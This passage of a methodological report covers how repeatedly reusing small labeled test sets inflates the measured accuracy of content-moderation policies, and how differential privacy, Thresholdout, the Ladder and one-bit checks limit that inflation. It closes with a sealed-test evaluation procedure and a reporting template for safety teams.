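The dataset in *Case as Judge* would allow a larger experiment. It contains 50,000 social media posts about conflict between men and women, which 20 expert moderators labeled under a written policy. Twenty policy experts could each tune the same first draft of the rules on a different random 100 of the 5,000 test posts, and all the results could be scored on the remaining 3,000. If tuning changed about 15% of each draft's decisions, the experiment would measure the average inflation in accuracy to within about 2 points. The margin for recall would be about 4 points, with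 30% of the posts violating the policy.

The researchers could also show half of the experts only the total score after each edit and show the other half every misclassified post. Comparing the two groups would give a first estimate of how much reading individual errors adds to inflation when people write the rules, although with 20 experts it could detect only a large difference.

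## Differential privacy and other ways to reuse a holdout set

A holdout set consists of labeled examples that a team keeps separate from those it uses to write its policy. Adaptive reuse makes the set's scores less reliable, and the obvious remedy is to label new examples. In 2015, computer scientists proposed a cheaper alternative, which lets the team consult the same set many times but limits how much each answer reveals about it. This can work well with tens of thousands of examples. With the few hundred in a typical golden set, the method either guarantees little or gives answers too noisy to use.

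### What differential privacy means

Researchers developed differential privacy to publish statistics about a group of people while hiding the data of any one of them. A randomized procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example, and any set O of possible outputs,

P[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × P[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ

Under differential privacy, replacing one example hardly changes the chance of any result. Suppose a procedure with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0 recommends a certain policy 40% of the time. If the forum's moderators replace one golden post with another, the procedure will recommend that policy between about 38% and 42% of the time. A small positive δ allows rare exceptions to this limit.

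An exact score is not differentially private, because replacing one of 200 posts can move it from 85% to 85.5% with certainty. The usual solution is to add random noise. Replacing one of n examples changes a score by at most 1/n, so adding noise from a Laplace distribution (symmetric with a sharp peak) with scale 1/(nε) makes a single score ε-differentially private.

### Why a private procedure can't overfit much

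Suppose a differentially private procedure uses the golden set to choose a policy. Pick any post in the set and imagine replacing it with a fresh one before the procedure runs. The chosen policy would then have no connection to the original post, so on average it would classify that post correctly as often as any other new post. With the original post back in the set, the chance of choosing each policy rises by a factor of at most e^ε. The same reasoning applies to every post, so

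average score on the set ≤ e^ε × average true accuracy

With ε = 0.05 and a true accuracy of 85%, the score averages at most 89.4%, so the inflation is at most 4.4 points.

Dwork and colleagues' paper on statistical validity proves that conclusions an analyst reaches through a differentially private procedure also hold, with high probability, for the population that supplied the data. The paper calls this a transfer theorem and notes that some experts already knew a weaker result of this kind for averages. In the version in their paper on holdout reuse, if the procedure that chooses a policy is τ-differentially private (ε = τ, δ = 0), the probability that the policy's score is too high by τ or more is at most 3e^(−τ²n), where n is the number of examples. For a policy fixed in advance, the usual limit is e^(−2τ²n). Ruling out an overestimate of 5 points or more with 95% confidence therefore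 takes about 1,640 examples instead of 600. With 200 examples, the first formula gives 1.8, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

The guarantee also covers anything people or software produce from a private procedure's output, with the same ε and δ, as long as they don't go back to the data. Each later result depends on the data only through that output, so its probability can't change by more than the output's probabilities do. The guarantee therefore still holds when the moderators discuss the noisy scores and write a new draft, and nobody needs to model how they think.

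Repeated questions weaken the guarantee. If each of m answers is ε-differentially private, all of them together are mε-differentially private. A tighter bound that allows a small δ gives a total of about √(2m ln(1/δ)) × ε when ε is small, which grows with √m instead of m.

Adding independent noise to each answer gives the main practical improvement. Dwork and colleagues proved that a fast algorithm that does this needs only about √m × (log m)^(3/2) / τ^(5/2) examples, up to a constant, to answer m adaptively chosen questions, whereas exact scores need a number proportional to m. Going from 20 questions to 400 then takes about 13 times as many examples (a factor of 4.5 from the square root and the rest from the logarithm), compared with 20 times for exact scores. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) later tightened these results. Another algorithm from the original paper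 can answer a number of questions almost exponential in n, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes that describe each example.

In the voting attack on random labels, with 4,000 labels and 100 submissions, adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 points to each score reduces the inflation from 5 points to 1.8. With 100 labels, the same noise reduces the inflation only from 29 points to 27. Reducing it to 8 points would require noise with a standard deviation of 20 points, and an honest team could learn little from scores that noisy.

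### Thresholdout, step by step

Thresholdout, from Dwork and colleagues' paper on holdout reuse, adds noise more selectively. The analyst can examine the training set freely (for a policy team, this would be the development set), but can reach the holdout set only through the algorithm. The algorithm starts with a threshold, such as 4 points, a noise level σ and a budget B. It adds Laplace noise of scale 2σ to the threshold, then does the following for each policy the analyst submits:

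1. If the budget is used up, refuse to answer.
2. Compute the policy's score on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. Add fresh noise of scale 4σ to the noisy threshold, and check whether the two scores differ by more than the result.
4. If they don't, return the training score.
5. If they do, return the holdout score plus noise of scale σ, reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold.

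In this invented example, the forum has thousands of posts in each set and a budget of two.

| Draft | Development score | Holdout score (hidden) | Threshold with noise | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 84.6% | 4.3 points | 85.0% | 2 |
| 2 | 88.0% | 86.1% | 3.7 points | 88.0% | 2 |
| 3 | 95.0% | 89.2% | 4.1 points | 89.5% | 1 |

For the first two drafts, the moderators get back the development-set score they already had and learn only that the holdout score is fairly close to it. The answer for draft 2 is 1.9 points above the holdout score, an error the method permits. Only draft 3, which fits the development set too closely, produces a number from the holdout set and uses some of the budget.

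The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, because successful checks reveal little. It grows faster with the budget, because each failure reveals more.

### The 2015 experiment

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data in which the attributes had no real relationship to the label. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlations with the label had the same sign in both sets and were at least one standard deviation from zero, then combined up to 500 of them into a classifier by majority vote.

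About 500 of the 10,000 attributes should pass both tests by luck alone. The 500-attribute classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the ordinary holdout set, but its true accuracy was 50%. The holdout set did not reveal the overfitting because the analyst had already used it to choose the attributes.

When the analyst instead consulted the holdout set through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 4 points, there was essentially no overfitting to it. The reported accuracy was still off by up to 4 points, as the threshold allows. In a second experiment, the researchers made 20 attributes weakly informative, so that a vote of those 20 was right about 60% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

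### Thresholdout on a golden set

Suppose a safety team wants Thresholdout's answers for 50 policies to be within 5 points of the truth, with a 5% chance of failure and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues' theorem sets the noise level at σ = τ / (96 ln(4m/β)), where τ is the tolerance, m the number of policies and β the chance of failure. Here that is 0.05 / (96 × 8.29), or 0.000063. Substituting it into the theorem's simpler sample-size condition gives

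n = 1,536 × B × ln(4m/β) / τ² = 1,536 × 1 × 8.29 / 0.0025 ≈ 5.1 million

The theorem also has an alternative condition, under which the required number of examples grows more slowly with the budget, but for a budget of one it requires about 726 million examples. Under the first condition, checking 5,000 policies instead of 50 raises the requirement only to 7.9 million, while raising the budget from one to five increases it to 25 million.

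Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not meant to be applied directly. Their experiment worked with 10,000 holdout examples and different settings. Thresholdout may therefore still work on sets smaller than 5 million examples, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The algorithm would work poorly with a small set. With 200 posts in each set and an accuracy of 85%, the chance difference between the development and holdout scores of a policy that used neither set has a standard deviation of 3.6 points. A threshold of 4 points would raise a false alarm for about a quarter of such policies, even before the algorithm adds noise. Raising the threshold to 7 points would prevent most false alarms, but a policy whose development score was 6 points too high would usually pass. With 10,000 examples in each set, the standard deviation is only 0.5 points, so a threshold of 4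 points works well.

The noise needed for privacy causes more trouble. Thresholdout needs σ = 0.2 to be 0.05-differentially private on 200 posts with a budget of one. The noise on any holdout score it returns would have a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, and the noise in each comparison would be four times as large.

### How much noise a useful guarantee needs

These figures come from worst-case proofs, and later researchers improved them. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, analyzed a method that adds normally distributed noise to every score. Their way of measuring the information in the noisy scores can be combined with the earlier limit based on capacity. If a team sees k scores on n examples, each with noise of standard deviation s, the average inflation of the policy it then chooses is at most

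√k / (2ns)

To keep that below 5 points, s must be at least 10√k / n. The table gives the required noise.

| Scores the team sees | 200 examples | 2,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| 10 | 15.8 points | 1.6 points | 0.3 points |
| 50 | 35.4 points | 3.5 points | 0.7 points |

With 200 examples and 50 scores, the noise would protect the team from overfitting mainly because the team could learn almost nothing from the scores. If one policy were truly 5 points better than another, it would get the higher noisy score only about 54% of the time. With 10,000 examples, the team would hardly notice the noise.

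This calculation limits only the average inflation. A guarantee for every score at once is harder to get. For 50 scores on 200 examples with 95% confidence, Rogers and colleagues' best formula gives a margin of error of more than 100 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 95,000 examples, whereas labeling a new sample for each policy would take 76,000 in total. Rogers and colleagues note that the proven limits beat this simple approach only when the dataset and the number of questions are both large.

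They therefore proposed a more flexible method, Guess and Check. The analyst uses one part of the data to guess each score and its margin of error, by any method, and a separate holdout set checks the guess. If the guess passes, the analyst sees only the guess. If it fails, the analyst gets a rounded holdout score, and the checks on later guesses become stricter. In simulations with up to 40,000 questions, Guess and Check answered roughly 100 times as many questions as the best worst-case limits allowed, and it beat the simple approach once the dataset had at least 2,000 examples. With 200 posts for checking, though, the simpler of their two tests can't confirm a margin smaller than about 11 points for the first policy, or 18 points for the fiftieth.

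### Releasing a score only for a clear improvement

Other methods limit what they reveal instead of adding noise. The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, compares each submission's score with the best so far. If the new score is better by at least a set step, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the entrant can't learn from small changes in score.

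Blum and Hardt proved that, with the Ladder, the error in the best published score grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3) for k submissions scored on n examples, compared with √(k/n) when entrants see exact scores. Their practical version sets the step size automatically, requiring an improvement larger than one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. In their test on random labels, the voting attack biased the Ladder's scores only slightly. When they reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, the rankings barely changed.

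A golden set is too small for the proof to be useful. With 200 examples and 50 submissions, even the best step size allows an error of 56 points. The automatic version has no such proof, and Blum and Hardt call its significance test mainly heuristic because it doesn't correct for repeated use.

The Ladder's test can still accept many useless edits when moderators build a policy one edit at a time. Suppose they try 20 edits on 200 posts. Each edit changes the decision on a different ten posts, and each change is as likely to be wrong as right. The Ladder accepts an edit if at least seven of its ten changes are right, which happens 17% of the time. On average, the accepted edits raise the score by a total of 8.2 points without improving the policy. Accepting every edit that raised the score would have added 12.3 points, so the Ladder removes only a third of the inflation.

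### One-bit answers

SparseValidate, also from Dwork and colleagues' paper on holdout reuse, gives even less information. The analyst can ask any yes-or-no question about the holdout set, such as whether a policy scores more than 5 points lower there than on the development set. The algorithm answers without adding noise, but it limits both the total number of questions and the number of "yes" answers, which serve as warnings.

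The algorithm's guarantee comes from counting what the analyst could have learned. If the algorithm stops at the first alarm, every earlier answer is "no", so the moderators always have the same information when they write the next draft. Their 50 drafts are therefore equivalent to a list written in advance, and the correction for a fixed list applies. If the algorithm allows five alarms, the drafts can depend on when the earlier alarms occurred. That gives about 2.4 million possible drafts, but the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of that number.

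The next table shows, for 50 policies, how many examples each method needs for a margin of error of 5 points with 95% confidence, and the margin each can guarantee with 200 examples. For the one-bit checks, the margin applies to the hidden holdout scores that the answers depend on. For the Ladder, it applies to the best score so far.

| Method | What the team sees | Examples for a 5-point margin | Margin with 200 examples |
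|---|---|---|---|
| All policies fixed in advance | Every score | 1,520 | 14 points |
| One-bit checks, one alarm allowed | Yes or no | 1,520 | 14 points |
| One-bit checks, five alarms allowed | Yes or no | 3,700 | 21 points |
| A new sample for each policy | Every score | 76,000 | 97 points |
| Noise on every score | Noisy scores | 95,000 | Over 100 points |
| The Ladder | Clear new records | 260,000 | 56 points |
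| Thresholdout, budget of one | Mostly development scores | 5.1 million | Over 100 points |

All these figures come from general formulas that hold for any accuracy. For policies about 85% accurate, a normal approximation reduces the 14-point margins to about 8 points. One-bit checks, which let a team learn that something is wrong but not what the score is, are the only kind of adaptive reuse in the table that comes close to working on a golden set.

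### Recent uses with AI agents

Interest in these methods has revived because AI agents can now test hundreds of changes to a system without human help. Bertran and colleagues gave Claude agents a one-bit version of the Ladder, which told them only whether each new model beat the best so far. On all eight datasets, these agents did at least as well on held-out data as agents that saw full scores. Either the exact scores helped little, or the agents mostly tried changes large enough for one bit to suffice.

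With 5,000 validation examples and limits of 50 submissions and seven improvements, the guaranteed margin was 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. With 200 examples, the same formula gives margins of 12 and 24 points. A refinement for accurate classifiers can reduce these margins by up to half.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* proposes REUSE, a method that also reveals only whether it accepted a change. For each possible history of acceptances and rejections, REUSE sets aside part of an overall 5% chance of error, so it requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. In a test with 2,000 examples and 200 rounds, keeping the best candidate improved true accuracy by 7.04 points and overstated the gain by 0.43 points. REUSE improved true accuracy by 7.02 points, overstated the gain by 0.05 points, and accepted no useless changes in 30 runs.

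On a golden set, the same rule would reject nearly every edit. If a team submits one edit per round and REUSE has rejected the first nine, the tenth must change at least 14 decisions, all for the better, which is a 7-point improvement on 200 posts. A clarification that fixes four posts could never pass.

*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated attacker made 8,000 submissions against a set of only 200 examples and saw only the scores. With exact scores, the attacker produced a gap of 3.24 on the paper's scale, about twice the threshold for a successful attack, in all 20 runs. Rounding the scores or using the Ladder reduced the gap to zero. Simple restrictions can therefore stop a particular attack on a small set even without a useful guarantee. The test didn't measure whether an honest developer could still make progress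 under those restrictions.

Allouah and Duchi also calculated how much of the Ladder's protection developers lose when they follow several criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the number of examples needed to track the best of k submissions grows with log k. If the number of criteria grows at least in proportion to log k, the number of examples needed grows with √k, as it does for general adaptive questions. In their benchmark attacks, an attacker that learned only of new overall records ranked first on the reused data but not on the held-out data in 49% of trials. With task-by-task feedback, this happened in 95% of trials.

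*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) avoids reuse altogether by requiring developers to freeze each candidate before collecting a new sample to test it. None of these experiments had people revise a content policy, so it is unknown how well policy experts would work with one-bit answers.

### Reading the examples removes the protection

All the methods that reuse a holdout set assume the analyst learns about the set only through the algorithm's answers. Bertran and colleagues enforced this by keeping the validation examples out of the agents' workspace. REUSE also requires that the evaluation set play no part in development, and its guarantee fails if a developer has read the set.

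The definition of differential privacy shows why reading the posts matters so much. Suppose the moderators read the post about the fake cheat program, and there is a 90% chance that they will name the program in the policy. If the golden set had contained a different post instead, the chance would have been one in 10,000. Replacing one post changes the probability of naming the program by a factor of 9,000, so with δ = 0, ε must be at least ln 9,000, or about 9.1. The limit of 4.4 points on inflation required an ε of 0.05. Adding noise to later scores doesn't help, because the policy already contains information from the post.

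A team could try to make item-level feedback private by sometimes giving the wrong answer about whether the model classified a post correctly. With ε = 0.05 for each post, the feedback would be right only 51% of the time, which makes it nearly useless for finding mistakes. The experts would also have to work without seeing the posts, because the text alone can suggest an exception to a rule.

A language model that helps write the policy can cause the same problem if its training data included the examples. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and for tasks such as ImageNet they made the agents train models from scratch instead of starting from ones that might have been trained on the validation images.

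Policy teams often break the assumption before they calculate any scores. The experts who label a golden set have read every post in it, and in many teams they also write the policy. Even if they see only one-bit answers after that, they can still write a rule with a particular post in mind.

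## An evaluation procedure for safety teams

A small team can avoid most of these problems by keeping some labeled posts away from everyone who edits the policy. Fang and colleagues describe a procedure for this with three stages. In the Explore stage, the team reads errors on a development set while it writes candidate policies. In the Select stage, it chooses one finished candidate by its score on a validation set, and in the Evaluate stage, it scores that candidate on a sealed test set. They wrote the procedure for social scientists who label texts with language models. A safety team also has to deal with rare violations and with policies that keep changing.

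### Dividing 600 posts

Suppose the game forum has 600 posts that users reported for cheating, and experts have labeled 200 of them violating and 400 harmless. Fang and colleagues suggest using 10–20% of the labels to explore, 40–60% to select and 20–30% to evaluate. The forum could divide its posts like this:

| Set | Posts | Violating | Harmless | What the policy's editors see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
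| Development | 120 | 40 | 80 | Posts, labels and every error |
| Validation | 330 | 110 | 220 | Total scores for each finished candidate |
| Sealed test | 150 | 50 | 100 | Total scores for one policy, at the end |

These percentages are a rule of thumb. A team that will compare only two or three candidates could move 150 posts from the validation set to the sealed set, which would double the number of violating posts in the final test.

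The team should assign related posts as a group, so that an exception written for one copy of a post can't raise the sealed score through another copy. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021) describes this leak for trained models and measures it by finding each test item's closest match in the training data. Different posts by one author can cause a similar leak. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) warns that a model may learn to recognize a person's style instead of the condition it should detect.

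*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) split its data by a rule that a small team can copy. It kept all records with the same scenario and user request on one side of the split, and gave every copy of a duplicated record the same assignment. It fixed the test set before training anything and never redrew it. For the forum, a script could group posts that have the same author or nearly the same text, then assign whole groups at random while keeping violating posts at a third of each set. This might take an afternoon.

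In the sealed set, it's best to keep only one post from each group, because related posts add little information. The test set in *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) has 42,899 examples, but all come from 1,400 source items, combined with different models, attacks and settings. A margin of error that treated the 42,899 examples as independent would be much too narrow.

Someone who doesn't edit the policy should make the split, hold the sealed posts and run the final test. The people who label the sealed posts shouldn't edit the policy either. In a team of three, two people could edit while the third holds the sealed set, perhaps with help from a moderator outside the team. The main drawback is that the third person can't give advice on wording.

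### Setting the targets before editing

Before the forum's team first edits the rules, it writes down which metrics it will report, what scores it needs, how it will treat ambiguous posts, and how many candidates it will compare. For example, it might require a recall of at least 85% and a false positive rate of at most 8%. This takes one meeting and prevents the team from later lowering its targets or switching to a metric that makes the results look better.

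Fang and colleagues recommend basing the target on how the team will use the labels and how well human experts agree. If two moderators agree on only 85% of posts, the team has little reason to demand 95% from a model. With a target, the team also knows when to stop editing.

Pinterest sets such limits separately for each policy. According to Dobi and colleagues, the company launches a new measure of how often users see violating content only if the language model's results are close enough to those of human reviewers. The human result for each item is the majority vote of three reviewers.

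### Reading errors and logging changes

During the first stage, the editors can use the 120 development posts however they like. They can read every error, ask the model for its reasoning, and quote posts in the policy as worked examples. All worked examples must come from this set. Overfitting to these posts does no harm, because the team won't report the score on them. Fang and colleagues also advise against publishing the posts and labels before the test, since they could end up in a model's training data.

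The team should log each version of the policy with the date, the reason for the change, the model version and settings, and the score. This takes a few minutes per edit. With the log, the team can report how many versions it tried and undo a change that made things worse.

The team should record label changes in the same log, with the old label, the new one and the reason. To avoid the bias from reviewing only disagreements, a reviewer should check labels without seeing the model's decisions and apply any new rule to every post it affects. If a rule's meaning changes, someone outside the editing team has to relabel the validation and sealed posts using the new text.

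### Choosing a policy with few queries

Suppose the forum's editors finish five candidates. They freeze the wording and send all five to the person who runs the validation test, who returns the recall and false positive rate for each. Among the candidates that reach 85% recall, the team picks the one with the lowest false positive rate. It doesn't report that candidate's scores as the policy's accuracy, because scores chosen as the best of five are likely to overstate it.

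Small differences between candidates are weak evidence that one is better. If two candidates disagree on 12 posts and one of them is right on eight, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 39% of the time. The team could then choose the shorter policy.

Fang and colleagues allow no further edits once the team has seen the validation scores. If all the candidates fail, the team may have to return to the development set anyway, and it could limit itself in advance to two batches of candidates. Extra batches make the validation scores less trustworthy and could lead the team to choose a worse policy, but they don't bias the sealed score, because nobody has used the sealed posts.

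### Scoring the sealed set once

The team now freezes the policy, the model version and all settings, and runs the policy on the 150 sealed posts. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the team can average several runs, as long as it chose the number of runs beforehand.

After this point, even a formatting change would produce an untested policy. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that rewriting a safety policy without changing its content reversed up to 9.1% of decisions, beyond those that changed when the same policy was run twice.

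Suppose the policy catches 45 of the 50 violating posts, a recall of 90%. A Wilson interval shows how far the true recall could be from this figure. For a measured rate p on n posts, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The more familiar interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for high rates and small samples. If the policy caught all 50 violating posts, this interval would run from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval would run from 93% to 100%. The table shows Wilson intervals for a measured recall of 90%.

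| Violating posts in the sealed set | Caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |
| 500 | 450 | 87% to 92% |

The forum's result is therefore consistent with a true recall well below its 85% target. With 50 violating posts, a policy passes if it catches at least 43. A policy with a true recall of 90% would fail this test 12% of the time, and one with 80% would pass 19% of the time.

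The team could be stricter and require the whole interval to lie above 85%. The policy would then have to catch at least 48 of the 50 posts, and one with a true recall of 90% would fail 89% of the time. The set would need several hundred violating posts to give such a policy a good chance of passing. A team that can't collect that many should decide beforehand whether it would rather risk launching a weak policy or rejecting a good one.

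### If the sealed score disappoints

Suppose the policy catches 39 of the 50 violating posts, or 78%, after scoring 94% on the validation set. The confidence interval runs from 65% to 87%. The team can check for technical faults, such as running the wrong version of the policy, and repeat the test if it finds one. Otherwise, it should report 78% as the result. The policy may still be useful in a less demanding role, such as sorting posts for human moderators.

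If the editors read the 11 missed posts and revise the policy, the sealed set's 150 posts become development data, and the next version needs a new sealed set. If two experts each take three minutes per post, labeling another 150 posts takes 15 hours of work in total.

Scoring the runner-up from the validation stage on the same posts takes less work, but it turns the sealed set into a second validation set. If the team does this, it should report both results instead of only the better one.

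If the team keeps testing a policy until it passes, the policy may pass by chance, even with a fresh sealed set each time. A policy with a true recall of 80% has a 19% chance of passing each test and a 65% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. The team should therefore report earlier failures along with the final score.

### Sampling when violations are rare

The forum's sealed score applies to posts that users reported. Many violations never get reported, and Dobi and colleagues point out that some users don't report harmful content because they were looking for it. The team has to sample from all posts to learn how the policy performs on them.

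If 1% of posts break the rules, a random sample of 600 will contain about six violations. The team can find more by using an older classifier's risk scores to decide which posts to label. Suppose the forum had 100,000 posts last month. The 5,000 with the highest scores include 700 violations, and the other 95,000 include 300. Labeling 300 random posts from each group would find about 43 violations, seven times as many as a simple random sample. At Pinterest, a similar method raised the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 times.

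This sample overrepresents the high-risk group, so each sampled post needs a weight equal to the number of forum posts it stands for. The weight is 5,000 / 300, or about 17, for posts in the high-risk group and 95,000 / 300, or about 317, for posts in the low-risk group. The table shows a possible result.

| | High-risk sample | Low-risk sample | Unweighted rate | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
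| Violating posts caught | 39 of 42 | 0 of 1 | 91% | 64% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 26 of 258 | 3 of 299 | 5.2% | 1.4% |

The weighted false positive rate is much lower than the unweighted one because most of the forum's harmless posts are easy to recognize. The weighted recall is much less certain because it depends heavily on the single violation in the low-risk sample. If the policy had caught that post, the weighted recall would have been 95%. A Wilson interval doesn't account for these unequal weights, so the team needs a method for weighted samples. The team could also report recall for the high-risk group alone and say that recall on other posts is unknown.

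Labeling more low-risk posts would help. Pinterest gives every item some chance of selection, with a larger chance for items that have more views or higher risk scores. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that this narrowed the margin of error, but that relying too strongly on the risk score widened it. The margin was nearly three times as wide when they raised the score to the fourth power as when they used the score itself.

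A team can also use the classifier to estimate how common violations are, but it has to correct for the classifier's mistakes. If r is the recall and f is the false positive rate, the estimated share of violating posts is

(share flagged − f) / (r − f)

If the policy flags 1.5% of all posts, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.7%, the corrected share of harmful posts is 0.9%. But if the team measured that false positive rate from seven mistakes on 1,000 harmless posts, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.4%, and the corrected share could be from about 0.1% to 1.3%. Pinterest applies the correction when the false positive rate is at least about a tenth of the measured share, and in this example it is nearly half.

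### Renewing the sets after launch

A sealed score becomes outdated as users change what they post, which is one reason Pinterest runs daily human checks and refreshes its golden sets. According to Tian and colleagues, Pinterest publishes each golden set as a numbered, unchangeable version and ties every label to a specific policy version. Engineers then check the model separately on the newest items, where a drop in quality can show that content has changed.

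Medical regulators have a similar problem, because test cases are expensive and companies want to use them again. In the US, the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers software that helps radiologists find abnormalities in scans. The agency discourages repeated use of test data, but lists controls for companies that do reuse it:

- Draw each test set at random from a larger collection that keeps growing.
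- Retire cases that no longer reflect current practice.
- Set a small limit on how many times each case can be used.
- Keep developers away from the cases and give them only summary results.
- Log every use of the data.

The FDA also asks companies to report results separately for new and reused cases. The forum could do this by building its next sealed set from 75 old posts and 75 new ones. But each half would contain only about 25 violating posts, so the forum would notice only a very large difference in recall between them.

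Moving posts in one direction is simpler. New posts enter the sealed set, and after the test they go to the development set, where the editors can read them. If the forum labels 50 new posts a month, it will have a new sealed set of 150 every quarter.

### When there aren't enough labels

A team with only 100 or 200 labels may not be able to spare enough for a useful sealed set. Several methods make better use of a small set, but most work only when the list of policies is fixed or when software does the editing.

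Tsamardinos, Greasidou and Borboudakis (2018), in *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation*, developed a correction that works directly on stored predictions. Applied to the forum's five candidates, it has four steps:

1. Save every candidate's decision on each of the 330 validation posts.
2. Draw 330 posts at random from the set, allowing repeats. On average, this leaves out about 37% of the posts.
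3. Find the candidate that scores best on the drawn posts, and score it on the posts left out.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and average the scores from step 3.

The average estimates how well the best-scoring candidate does on posts that weren't used to choose it. The method needs no new labels or further calls to the language model.

The bootstrap fails if the editors have already read the posts. In an earlier example, ten repairs raised the forum's golden-set score from 85% to 95%, while true accuracy rose only to 89%. The final draft correctly classified every post that the first draft did, so it would score at least as high on any sample drawn from the set. The bootstrap would therefore report about 95% without correcting the inflation, because the narrow exceptions that raised the original score would also raise the score on the left-out posts.

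Another option is to test all the candidates on one large set and require stronger evidence for each. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, did this with 20 prompts for detecting attacks on chatbots, which they generated from training data and tested on a separate set. They accepted a prompt only if they could show with 90% confidence, after allowing for all 20 comparisons, that it missed less than a chosen share of attacks. They then picked the accepted prompt that blocked the fewest harmless inputs.

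This way, the forum could combine its validation and sealed sets, which together contain 160 violating posts. With five candidate policies and a target of 85% recall, a policy would qualify if it missed at most 14 of those posts, a measured recall of 91%. A single policy tested on the sealed set alone would meet the same standard only if it missed at most three of the 50 violating posts there, a measured recall of 94%.

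Small sets still make this difficult. One of Jawad and colleagues' four collections had only 149 attacks for testing prompts. To show that a prompt missed less than 10% of attacks, they needed it to miss at most five of the 149, and no prompt qualified with either of the two models they tried. On all four collections, every prompt they accepted stayed within its limit on a further test set. The guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of attacks or prompts revised after reading the test errors. They also tried one of the private holdout methods described earlier, which revises prompts using restricted feedback from the test set, and it found an acceptable prompt in every setting.

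Nested cross-validation tests the whole tuning procedure instead of one policy. A team using an automatic optimizer could divide its labels into five parts, run the optimizer from scratch on four of them, including any choice between prompts, and score the result on the fifth. It would repeat this until each part had been used once for scoring, average the five scores, and then run the optimizer on all the labels to produce the final policy. Varma and Simon used this approach to avoid the bias they had found in ordinary cross-validation. It can take a lot of computation for trained classifiers. Ten parts and 20 settings require 2,011 rounds of training, according to the formula that Tsamardinos and colleagues give.

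The average score reflects how well the optimizer's policies usually perform, so the final policy could be better or worse. If the team only compares finished policies, nested cross-validation adds little because, as Fang and colleagues point out, a fixed prompt gives the same answers however the team divides the posts.

Human editors can't start from scratch five times, because they remember the posts and the rules they wrote for them. The forum would need five editors who had never seen the posts and didn't talk to one another. Some studies of radiologists leave a gap between two readings of the same scans so that the readers forget them, but a gap wouldn't help much here, because an editor who has forgotten a post may still remember the exception they wrote for it.

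Fresh posts from live traffic avoid the memory problem because they are too new for anyone to have read before. They work well if the team labels a random sample that includes posts the policy let through. If moderators check only flagged posts, they can measure precision but not recall, because they never see the violations the policy missed. If violations are rare, however, a random sample will contain few of them.

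### Cost, frequent changes and regression tests

A sealed set withholds expensive expert labels only until the test. The forum seals a quarter of its labels, and its editors can learn from them afterward. A team can also set aside unlabeled posts and have experts label them once the policy is final. This costs no more, guarantees that the labels follow the final wording, and means that nobody has read the posts before. If the team can afford only 20 violating posts in the sealed set, a score of 90% on them could reflect a true rate anywhere from 70% to 97%. It would then be more honest to describe the policy as untested, launch it with human review, and measure its accuracy on live posts.

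A team that changes its policy every week would use up sealed sets too quickly. It could save them for major releases and label 50 random live posts each week. It would score the current policy on the new posts before letting the editors read them, so every score would come from posts that had no influence on the version being tested. Fifty posts give only a rough estimate of one version's accuracy, but three months of results would show how well the team's policies usually work.

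When the rules change substantially, Tian and colleagues recommend relabeling the golden set under the new policy and comparing the old and new labels. This shows which kinds of content the change affects before anyone rewrites the prompt. If the set is sealed, someone other than the editors would have to do the relabeling and comparison.

Regression tests do need the same examples every time. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends a set of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every change. In one of the paper's tests, adding general-purpose rules to a prompt reduced the number of answers that met requirements for content and citations from 26 of 30 to 9 of 30. A team can catch a failure like that with examples it has already used many times. Pinterest also reruns the same model and prompt on a fixed version of its golden set to detect technical faults. The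 forum could use its development set for both kinds of test and report the result as "118 of 120 regression cases passed", not as accuracy.

### What to report

If the forum's policy catches 45 of 50 violating posts and wrongly flags 5 of 100 harmless ones, the team could publish this statement:

> Policy version 2.3, run on the named model version at temperature 0, caught 45 of 50 violating posts (90%; 95% interval 79% to 96%) and wrongly flagged 5 of 100 harmless posts (5%; interval 2% to 11%). The targets, set before editing began, were at least 85% and at most 8%. The test posts were a random sample of posts that users reported between July and September, and shared no authors with the posts used for editing. Two experts who did not edit the policy labeled them without seeing the model's decisions. The editors wrote 23 versions and compared five on a validation set. These results come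 from the only sealed test. They do not apply to posts that nobody reported.

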